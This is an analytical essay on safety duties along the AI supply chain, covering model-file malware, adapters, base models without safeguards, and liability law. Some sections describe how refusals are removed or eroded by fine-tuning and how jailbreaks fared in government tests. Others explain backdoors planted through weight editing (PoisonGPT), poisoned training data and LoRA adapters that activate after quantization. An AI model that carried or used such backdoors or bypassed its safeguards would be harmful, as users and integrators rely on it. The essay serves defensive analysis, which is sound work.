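The essay's title is broader than its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and grant some exceptions. They want developers to train models to refuse requests for sexual material involving children, because it is harmful however it is used. They exclude overreliance on medical and legal advice from the essay's scope, but say that studying models makes sense for that problem. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system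 around it, and that deciding which takes skill.

One way to decide whether a question can be answered for a single part is to check whether the answer would change if the part were used in a different product.

| Question about the part | Does the answer change with the product? |
|---|---|
| Is the file identical to the one its publisher released? | No |
| Does the file run code when a program loads it? | No, though it can change with the program that loads it |
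| Does the chat template match the model's training? | No, once the integrator knows which model it is for |
| Does the model state the correct maximum dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult? | No |
| Is the model's advice about paracetamol safe? | Yes |
| Is it acceptable for the model to write persuasive emails? | Yes |

The system-property argument covers only the last two rows, so it gives no reason to reject a requirement on the first four. The code in the insurer's pickle file would have copied the claims database even if the engineers had been building a poetry generator, as long as it could access the database.

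Medical advice appears twice because people tend to confuse whether it is correct with whether it is safe for the person reading it. A wrong maximum dose is wrong in every product, and a developer can test for it on the model alone. But a dose that is right for a healthy adult can still harm someone who drinks wine every evening. The same answer might be fine in a reference tool for pharmacists, who would know to ask about alcohol, but only the integrator knows who will be reading it.

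Whether a model file can run hidden code depends almost entirely on the file, but also on the software that loads it. Keras, a popular library for building models, has a "safe mode" that is meant to block such code. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found that Keras ignored this setting without warning when a user loaded a file in its older format, so code in the file ran. The Keras team fixed the problem in version 3.11.3, so the same file could be dangerous in one version and blocked in the next.

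A sensible requirement would therefore have to name the loading software and its version as well as the file. This is inconvenient but manageable, because a supplier can test a file with the few programs commonly used to load it, even though nobody can test it in every product that someone might build.

### Disclaimers and unpaid suppliers

Most countries make it a crime to spread malicious code on purpose, but they do not require people to check a file for it before sharing. This has a lot to do with how programmers came to share software. People who give code away usually attach a licence that supplies it "as is", with no promise that it works or is safe. The Apache License 2.0, which covers vLLM and many open models, makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using" the work.

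This seems fair when the part is free, though a legislature can override it, as the EU has done for defective products. Industrial buyers often set requirements for parts in a contract and refuse to pay for anything that misses the specification. An integrator who downloads a free adapter can't do this because there is no payment to withhold.

Companies that charge for their models may not promise much more. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, published a model bill on product liability, partly because leading developers routinely disclaim liability in their contracts with other businesses. This passes the risk to companies that can do little to test the model. The institute is arguing for its own bill here. A large customer can presumably negotiate better terms, but a two-engineer team probably can't.

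Technical documentation often passes responsibility along in the same way. Digregorio and colleagues examined five model-building frameworks and five hubs, and found that most only partly addressed the dangers of loading a model, often leaving them to the user. Skops, a library for saving and sharing models, lists the untrusted contents of a file for the user to review. PyTorch Hub downloads code from a repository and runs it without scanning it.

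When the researchers reported the Keras flaw, Google's security team at first declined to fix it and told them, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." Users do rely on such names, according to the researchers' survey of practitioners. The developers of Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines, likewise defended its lack of authentication by saying users should run it only on a trusted network.

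Each of these positions is defensible on its own. The author of a library, for example, can't know who will use it or what they will load with it. But if every supplier leaves the check to the next person, the integrator has to do all the checking, and is often the least equipped to do it.

Many suppliers also lack the resources to meet requirements for individual components. For years, one overworked volunteer maintained XZ Utils, a compression program that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan helped him for more than two years, gained his trust and then planted a backdoor. A Microsoft engineer found it in 2024 after noticing that his logins were taking about half a second too long.

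A legal duty to audit every release would not have given the volunteer more time. He might well have stopped publishing, and companies that used his work for free would have had to maintain it themselves or go without. This is the best reason to exempt volunteers. But their lack of time is also a reason to worry about what they publish, since an attacker will prefer a project with one tired maintainer to one with a security department.

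### Parts that nobody can read

An engineer who distrusts an inference server can read its source code and, though the work is slow, find an instruction to send files abroad. She can't check a model's weights by reading them. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* (Sood and Zeadally, 2025) points out that suppliers distribute models as opaque files, so it is hard to tell a tampered model from a clean one without deep analysis. Reading the base model's 8 billion weights at one per second, without a break, would take one of the insurer's engineers about 250 years, and she still wouldn't know how the model answers questions about paracetamol.

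People test models by asking them questions, which works poorly for finding backdoors. Suppose a backdoor responds to one sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000³, or a trillion, such sequences, so an insurer's five hundred test questions are very unlikely to include the right one. Researchers have better methods than guessing, but a regulator could not yet write "the adapter must contain no backdoor" into a law and name a test that would prove compliance.

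Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) note in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that checking a file's integrity doesn't show that the file is safe, and that suppliers rarely tie their claims to the exact file they describe. For example, a supplier may truthfully report that it scanned an adapter, then upload a newer version and leave the old report beside it.

Other claims are much easier to test. An integrator can tell a file's format by inspecting it, and can often tell whether it contains extra code. Tan and colleagues want suppliers to declare both in a signed statement that applies to one exact file. The difficulty of reading weights is therefore a good explanation for the lack of rules on behaviour, but not for the lack of rules on formats.

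A standard can give people a reason to trust a part, though some people doubt that it would achieve much, since writing one does not change the part. In a discussion of the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, one contributor imagines putting the same metal rod into a car twice, once when a safety standard for such rods exists and once when it doesn't. The car is equally safe both times, but he thinks it would be foolish to use the rod without the standard, because the driver would have no good reason to trust it. Similarly, the insurer's adapter might be sound, but without a standard the engineers would be taking a risk by using it.

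The lack of tests probably also sustains itself. Suppliers have little reason to pay for a test that no rule requires, and lawmakers are reluctant to require a test that hardly anyone has tried.

### What one check costs

The strongest economic case for checking parts early is that the work needs doing only once. Suppose a thorough check of an adapter costs $5,000, and 1,000 integrators use the adapter. If the supplier does the check:

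1 × $5,000 = $5,000

If every integrator repeats it:

1,000 × $5,000 = $5,000,000

The other 999 checks mostly rediscover what the first one found. If the supplier passed on the cost, each integrator would pay $5.

In practice most of the integrators would skip the check, and this would be a sensible business decision. Suppose one adapter in 200 is bad, and a bad one costs each integrator who uses it $400,000. An integrator's expected loss is then $400,000 ÷ 200 = $2,000, which is less than the price of the check. But the 1,000 integrators together face an expected loss of $2 million, and nobody has spent the $5,000 that could have prevented much of it.

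Lawyers and economists would put the duty on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known critics of model-level safety, mention this principle when they suggest that suppliers that host models should have to monitor and report misuse.

Whether a check is worth its cost depends heavily on how many people use the part. With these figures, a perfect check pays for itself only if at least three integrators use the part, and most models on Hugging Face have very few users. A $5,000 check on each of its 3.19 million public models would cost about $16 billion, which is more than Nvidia is paying for Hugging Face itself. Checking only the 1.5% of models that account for nearly all downloads would cost about $240 million. That is much more reasonable, but those models would almost certainly not include the stranger's insurance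 adapter.

Cheap checks avoid this problem. Hugging Face already scans every upload for malware, and an automatic scan costs far less than $5,000. It would make sense to require cheap, automatic checks of everything and reserve expensive behavioural tests for popular models.

Putting all the duties on integrators could make products less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* as a game between a developer, who builds a general model, and a specialist, who adapts it for one use. Each can invest in making the product safer, and they share the revenue.

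A simplified version shows how it works. Let the developer bring safety up to a level *d* and the specialist raise it to a final level *s*. The product earns 2*s*, which the two split equally, and each pays the square of the safety they add:

developer's profit = *s* − *d*²

specialist's profit = *s* − (*s* − *d*)²

| Rule | Safety from developer (*d*) | Final safety (*s*) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
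|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Specialist must reach 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and specialist 1.2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With no rule, the developer and the specialist each add 0.5 to a product's safety, for a total of 1. Requiring the specialist to bring the product to 0.8 lowers safety by a fifth, even though products already exceed that level without the rule. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.8 with or without help, so it stops spending on safety. The specialist then pays for all the safety work and does only what the rule requires.

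A stricter rule on the specialist alone raises safety, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the specialist in business. If both have to meet a suitable standard, the product is safer and both earn more than with no rule, because each can count on the other's contribution.

The game treats safety as a single number and assumes that customers pay for it. This fits a model company and its business customers fairly well, but it fits the stranger badly, because he earns nothing from his adapter and would take it down rather than comply with a costly rule. The result is still a reason to be wary of laws that put nearly all their safety duties on the finished product.

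### Uses that suppliers cannot foresee

Suppliers argue that they can't be expected to make a part safe for every use, because they can't foresee every use. American courts have accepted this for decades. Mansfield (1995), in *Reflections on Current Limits on Component and Raw Material Supplier Liability*, describes a man who sued the supplier of a valve in a log-splitter that had trapped his legs. Other manufacturers had used the same valve in forklifts and rubbish trucks without any complaints that it was dangerous, and the court decided that the supplier had no duty to analyse the log-splitter's design.

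Mansfield defends such decisions on the grounds that investigating and warning about the hazards of every machine that might contain a valve could cost more than making the valve. He had represented the chemical company DuPont in cases of this kind, so he was not neutral. Even under the rule he defends, a supplier is liable for dangers that come with most or all uses of a part, and for parts that it made badly.

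The Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001) makes a similar distinction. A factory worker, McArthur Davis, lost three fingers and half a thumb in a metal press. The press had a light beam that stopped the machine when anything crossed it. But the factory's layout placed a robot in the beam's path, so the production line could run only with the beam switched off.

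The court held that the supplier of a part is liable in two situations. The first is when the part is "defective in itself" and the defect causes the harm. The second is when the supplier was substantially involved in building the part into a product and this involvement made the product defective. If liability went further, a supplier would have to employ experts to second-guess its customers' designs.

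This is close to the distinction between properties that depend on use and properties that don't. An adapter with hidden code that steals a database is defective in itself, whereas one that gives a model a breezy tone is a problem only in some uses, such as a medical app rather than a recipe app. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) also starts from these cases, and proposes that courts consider factors such as each party's expertise and the stage at which a safety measure would be most efficient.

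Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of the Character.AI app over the death of her son, who killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot on the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her proceed against Google as a "component part manufacturer". Her allegations included that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2025). Google said that it did not make the app "or any component part of it" (*Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, Claims Journal, 2025). The ruling decided only that the claim could go forward, but it suggests that a company that helps a customer build its model into a product can't always plead ignorance of how the model is used.

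### Tyres, brake hoses and chips

US law regulates brake hoses even though their manufacturers don't know whose cars they will end up in. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 106 requires a hydraulic brake hose to hold water at 4,000 pounds per square inch for two minutes without bursting, and to survive 35 hours on a machine that keeps flexing it. The hoses can be tested without a car because a burst hose is dangerous in any car.

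Tyres show how a rule on a part can work with a rule on the product. Each tyre has a maximum load, and the tyre maker must run samples for 34 hours at 120 kilometres an hour under increasing weight. The car maker must choose tyres that can carry the car. The tyre maker can therefore test its tyres without foreseeing every car, and the car maker doesn't have to repeat the endurance test.

Manufacturers certify both parts themselves, without government approval before sale. The regulator tests samples and can order a recall. Every tyre carries a code for the factory and week in which it was made, so the manufacturer can tell which ones to recall.

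Much of this could apply to models. Suppliers could self-certify that a file contains no executable code, and a regulator could test a sample of popular files. A signature identifying the publisher and exact version would serve the same purpose as the code on a tyre. Recalls would be harder, because a hub can delete a file but not the copies already downloaded.

Pressure tests have no good equivalent for a model's behaviour. Engineers understand how rubber fails, so if a hose survives 4,000 pounds per square inch, they can be fairly sure it will survive half that. Questions put to a model can't be placed on a similar scale, so its correct answers don't give the same assurance about a new question. A model that answers five hundred questions about painkillers correctly may get the next one wrong because "paracetamol" is misspelled.

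People also modify models after the original developer has tested them, whereas they rarely modify brake hoses. Even if the insurer's base model had a certificate for giving careful medical answers, the engineers could not rely on that certificate once they had loaded the adapter. They would have to test the model and adapter together.

Car electronics offer a closer parallel. ISO 26262, a voluntary international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a part for a vehicle the supplier hasn't seen. A chip maker might assume that another part of the car will detect a frozen chip within ten milliseconds and switch the motor off. The chip maker records this assumption, then designs and tests the chip around it. The company that builds the chip into a car must then check whether the assumption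 holds. If it doesn't, someone has to change the chip or the car, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

This answers much of the complaint about foreseeing every use, because the supplier has to describe only the use it had in mind. The insurer's adapter could have come with a short list:

- It works with one named version of the base model, at full precision.
- It needs the chat template that comes with it.
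- An output filter checks every reply before a member sees it.
- Nobody uses it to recommend doses of medicine.

The engineers would have found their missing filter in about a minute. The last item is harder to satisfy because members can type whatever they like, including questions about painkillers. A chip maker doesn't have to make this kind of assumption about a motor. An integrator can reduce the risk with instructions and filters, but can't confirm the assumption the way it would confirm a time in milliseconds.

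Suppliers could also abuse such lists. If a supplier lists the assumption that nobody will use its adapter for anything important, the list amounts to an "as is" licence in more technical language. Schnurr discusses a similar problem with suppliers who declare that their parts are not for high-risk systems. He would let them rule out such uses, but a supplier in a contract for a high-risk system could not rely on the declaration if its marketing showed that it had accepted that use. Under that rule, a supplier that sold an adapter labelled "for research only" but advertised it with testimonials from insurers would struggle to rely on the label.

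## Base models released without safeguards, or with safeguards removed

The insurer's engineers still don't know whether anyone trained their base model to refuse harmful requests, and its name may mislead them. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has had only pretraining, and Meta adds "Instruct" to the name of the version with safety training. Alibaba instead uses the plain name, Qwen3-8B, for the version with further training and calls the purely pretrained one Qwen3-8B-Base. An engineer who has learned one company's convention could easily download the wrong model from the other.

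### What safety training adds

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token by training on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. It gains nearly all of its knowledge at this stage, including how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take. It also learns how people write when they are wrong, because the web contains many examples.

In a second stage, which uses far less text, the developer trains the model to imitate examples of good conversations. People or other models then compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Safety training is the part of this stage that includes harmful requests among the examples, with a refusal as the preferred answer, so that the model learns to refuse them.

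A purely pretrained model also sometimes refuses, because its training text contains refusals, such as a pharmacist on a forum telling a stranger to see a doctor. But its answer depends on the kind of text it appears to be continuing. If a member asks about mixing paracetamol and wine, the model will probably give a warning when the preceding text resembles a hospital leaflet, but it might produce a cheerful reply from someone who has mixed the two for years when the text resembles a message board. The insurer's standing instruction makes the leaflet-style answer more likely, while a member's chatty writing makes it less likely.

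If the model gives a careful answer 19 times out of 20 and members ask 200 such questions a month, about 10 of the answers will not be careful. Safety training can make careful answers much more consistent, but this behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can change the weights can weaken it, sometimes without meaning to.

### What developers tell integrators to add

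Some developers disclose missing safeguards in their documentation. On its 2023 page for Mistral 7B, Mistral AI states that the model is "a pretrained base model and therefore does not have any moderation mechanisms". Meta's model card for Llama 4 (2025) also covers versions with safety training, but it still warns that LLMs are "not designed to be deployed in isolation". Meta expects integrators to add guardrails and supplies separate filter models for the purpose, but its model card, like Mistral AI's page, is only guidance.

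The advice makes sense because developers don't rely on safety training alone. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release, so that one can fail without disaster. In tests, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A company that hosts its own model can use all of these safeguards, but an integrator who downloads the weights gets only those added in training.

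In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Z.ai said that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the training is part of the weights, so anyone who runs the model on their own machine has to rebuild the screening and monitoring.

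Z.ai also held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. The delay could improve the model's own refusals, but the protections on Z.ai's hosted service still wouldn't apply to downloaded copies.

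### What government tests found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests open-weight models in roughly the form an integrator would run them. For the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on their own servers without adding filters.

Testers first sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. They then tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, and kept the one that worked best on each model. Even with the jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

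By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused during the 10 tasks CAISI ran from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark. In each task, a model receives a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and has to turn it into a working attack. CAISI ran the tasks to see when the safeguards would activate, and allowed up to 300 messages for each.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit. This seems to contradict CAISI's first result. The model probably reacts more to a stated harmful purpose than to the task itself, which would explain the difference. CAISI reached a similar conclusion from its own two tests.

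That kind of refusal would be of little help to the insurer. A member who asks about paracetamol and wine has no malicious purpose, so nothing in her wording would trigger a cautious response from a model like this.

CAISI's other results were more encouraging. It tried to hijack GLM-5.2 while the model worked as an agent, using 31 public attacks that hid instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents, and none succeeded. The model answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, but fewer than the other Chinese models.

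In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be a harder target. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting any of this.

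GLM-5.3 was a larger step. On 17 September CAISI described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind the best American models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives its ExploitBench score as 61.1%, against 100% for the best American result. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task this time, so the score isn't directly comparable with GLM-5.2's. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)).

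Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A model's lack of refusals matters more as that gap narrows, because refusals only make a difference for tasks the model can do.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its safety training intact. Anyone who hosts the weights can get around the model's refusals, so CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

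### Refusals that weaken by accident

The insurer's adapter could undo some of the safety training even if its author meant no harm. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, using Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. When tested on 330 harmful requests, the share of the model's answers rated as fully harmful rose from 0.3% before fine-tuning to 16.1% after. Fine-tuning on only a few deliberately harmful examples did far more damage.

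A plausible reason is that almost every example in a collection like Alpaca is a request followed by a helpful answer, so the model is trained to answer and hardly ever to refuse. The 20,000 question-and-answer pairs used to train the insurer's adapter probably have the same slant, because someone who wants a model to sound like an insurance clerk has little reason to include requests a clerk should refuse.

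Developers have had three years since Llama 2 to improve their safety training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested a range of published attacks and defences on more recent open models under uniform conditions and found that harmless fine-tuning examples could still compromise the safety of safety-trained models. How well an attack worked depended heavily on the model and didn't rise or fall steadily with its size, so an integrator can't assume that a bigger or smaller model would be safer to adapt.

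Developers can try to protect a model's safeguards by hardening the model before release, constraining the fine-tuning itself or repairing the model afterwards. Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one of these stages rarely worked against attacks from another.

Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse too much. Li and colleagues count both this and refusing too little as "safety alignment drift". For example, an insurer's assistant might refuse to discuss drugs when a member asks whether her plan covers hospital treatment after her son's overdose. The insurer would probably hear about this quickly, because members complain when they can't get an answer, though hardly anyone complains that an assistant was too willing to help.

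### Models with the refusals taken out

Some people deliberately remove a model's refusals and publish the result. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which means that someone has removed the model's refusals. These were about 0.2% of the hub's public models, but the October trending list showed that they were more popular than that share suggests.

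Anthropic's researchers tested the effect of removing refusals from GLM-5.3 and found no drop in its performance on science questions, according to Vonk. The original model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered version refused only 2% to 12%. In separate simulated tests, the altered version complied every time. Anthropic put the computing cost for an experienced team at about $1,200, which a hobbyist could afford.

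*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines what GLM-5.3 could do for an attacker. The model built complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. The researchers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the technique, but the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

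As Vonk points out, Anthropic sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, so the company benefits if readers conclude that open weights are dangerous. Anthropic also describes the model as released "without meaningful safeguards", although Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights to work on safeguards. But CAISI and the Japanese institute, which don't sell closed models, also found the model unusually capable. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that its abilities help defenders too.

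Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't necessarily fit that description, since it also has legitimate uses, such as answering a novelist's question about poisons. In early October, Hugging Face removed a copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. According to Stokel-Walker, a similar copy from the same account was still available in November, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Models that other accounts advertised for attacks also remained available, and Hugging Face did not answer his questions about the difference in treatment.

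On this evidence, the name an uploader chooses may matter more than what the model can do. That is understandable, because checking a name takes a hub far less work than testing a model. But the policy therefore gives an integrator little assurance about a model with a harmless-sounding name.

The people who make these models and tools do not see them as weapons. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, calls safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removal "turns a model into an answering machine". He has a point about legitimate uses, since a security tester may need working attack code to show a client that a flaw is real. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he objects to distributing the stripped models to everyone because this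 saves less capable criminals the work.

The harm so far is also in dispute. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, more than a month after its weights were released. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is short, and investigators would often struggle to identify the model behind an attack because a criminal who runs the weights on their own hardware leaves no account or log with a provider.

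The insurer shouldn't offer such a model to its members, whichever side of this argument is right. The bigger risk is that it uses one by accident. Someone could compress an uncensored model for laptops and upload it under a name that no longer mentions that its safeguards were removed. Another person might then train an insurance model on top of that copy. The insurer's engineers would have to trace the model back through each step to discover the removal. Separately, the files that come with an uncensored model's weights can contain malware.

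### False facts and poisoned training data

Other changes to a base model are much harder to notice than a missing refusal, which shows up when somebody makes a harmful request. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated one such change with a model it called PoisonGPT. Its staff edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face from an account called "EleuterAI", with one letter missing.

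The edited model's accuracy on a standard toxic-language benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points, or one question in 1,000. A buyer who compared the two scores would have no reason to suspect that the model had been edited.

Weight-editing attacks like PoisonGPT may be harder today, since Li and colleagues found that attacks which worked on earlier models had less effect on modern ones. Still, PoisonGPT showed that a model can be wrong about one chosen fact and behave normally elsewhere. For the insurer, a model that gives the wrong drug dose would be much worse than one that names the wrong astronaut.

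An attacker can also poison a model's training data by publishing web pages that its developer will collect. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to teach the model a backdoor that made it produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the input. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size.

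The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the training text shrank as the models grew:

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. One person could write 250 web pages, whereas almost no one could write a fixed percentage of a modern training set.

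The implications for the insurer's base model are less clear. Its 8 billion parameters are within the range the researchers tested, but it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 58 times as many as their largest model. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that made a model give dangerous medical advice might need more documents or might not survive later training. An attacker would also have to get the pages past the developer's filters. The study suggests that poisoning is easier than people thought, but does not show that anyone has done it to a popular model.

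If someone did, the developer might not know, and the engineers could have a genuine, signed copy of a poisoned model.

### Why good benchmark scores don't help

Most published benchmarks consist of exam questions, mathematics problems or programming tasks. A model should answer every item, so it loses no marks for failing to refuse. A model with its refusals removed might score slightly higher than the original if the original sometimes refused harmless chemistry questions. This is why Anthropic's altered version of GLM-5.3 could keep its science results while losing nearly all its refusals.

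Tests of refusal are becoming easier to find. On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index that scores how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model should score badly if it refuses either everything or nothing. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026).

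An index like this could expose a model whose safeguards have been removed, but only if somebody runs it on that copy. The insurer can't use the original's score to judge a repackaged version from another account, or the original with a stranger's adapter loaded. The index would also be a poor way to find a poisoned model. The false fact in PoisonGPT was unrelated to harmful requests, and the test questions would almost certainly not include a backdoor's trigger.

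## Adapters made by third parties

An adapter can change a large part of what a model does, though people tend to treat adapters as minor settings because the files are so small.

### How a small file changes a large model

Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices, and each layer of the model multiplies its input by several of them. LoRA leaves the original matrices alone and learns a correction for each one it covers:

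W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here *W* is one of the base model's matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns, and *W'* is the version the adapted model uses. The adapter's maker trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*. *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, so their product *BA* is the same size as *W*. The rank *r* is usually small, such as 8 or 16. The maker also chooses α, which controls the strength of the correction. If α is 32 and *r* is 16, the model adds twice the product to *W*.

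For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the sizes are:

numbers in *W*: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

numbers in *A* and *B*: (16 × 4,096) + (4,096 × 16) = 131,072

The adapter therefore stores about 0.8% as many numbers as the matrix it changes. Makers often adapt only some of the model's matrices, which saves more space. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, give the size of an adapter for Llama-2-7B as about 10 megabytes, while the full model takes up 14 gigabytes.

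Although the adapter is only 0.8% of the size of *W*, its correction can change all 16.8 million numbers in *W* at once. This is because multiplying *B* by *A* produces a full-size matrix. The rank limits only how varied the changes can be. At rank 16, the correction can respond to 16 independent features of the layer's input, and a backdoor may need only one.

The value of α is normally in the adapter's settings file. Changing it from 32 to 64 would double every correction, but an engineer who compared only the weight file with the original would find no difference.

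### Merged into the weights or loaded on request

An integrator can merge an adapter by calculating *W'* once for every matrix and saving the result as an ordinary model. The merged model runs as fast as the base model and needs no special software. However, the adapter is no longer a separate file, so people who download the merged model may not know that it contains one. Tools that inspect adapters can't examine it unless the user has the exact base model to subtract.

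The alternative is to keep the adapter separate and apply it during each request. If *x* is the list of numbers entering a layer, the server calculates:

W'x = Wx + (α/r)B(Ax)

*A* reduces the 4,096 numbers in *x* to 16, and *B* expands those 16 back to 4,096. These two steps add less than 1% to the number of multiplications for this matrix. *W* stays the same, so several adapters can share one copy of the base model.

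Each combination of base model and adapter needs its own tests. If an insurer uses a third party's adapter for members and another adapter on the same base model to summarise claims for staff, it is in effect running two models, even though its records may list only one.

### Why tests of the base model say little

A test of the base model measures *Wx*, but members receive answers that also depend on the adapter's correction. The size of this correction varies with the input and can be close to zero for every input on a test list.

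For example, suppose a layer's input has three numbers and *A* is the single row (0, 0, 1). For the input (5, 2, 0), *Ax* is 0 and the adapter does nothing. For the input (5, 2, 3), *Ax* is 3, and the maker can choose *B* to turn that into whatever change they want. Real adapters affect almost every input a little, and real triggers are spread over many numbers, but a backdoor works in much the same way, by responding strongly to something that rarely appears.

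Engineers have to test the adapter together with the base model, at the precision they will use in service, because quantization changes the base model's weights. For example, if the rounding step is 0.1, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4. The difference is small, but an attacker who knows the base model can work out the pattern of these differences in advance.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, trained adapters to exploit that pattern. The adapters behaved normally on the full-precision model but gave the attacker's chosen answer once someone quantized it. The researchers tested three tasks (moderating content, judging the tone of financial text and choosing which software function to call) and five quantization methods. The attack doesn't require the user to type a secret phrase; a moderation adapter might, for instance, label every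 request about a certain illegal drug as safe.

The attacker controls only the adapter and does not need to know how the victim will quantize the model. The researchers recommend testing the adapter before and after quantization and comparing the decisions. If the insurer later compresses its model so that it can rent a cheaper machine, it should repeat its tests, even though it has installed nothing new.

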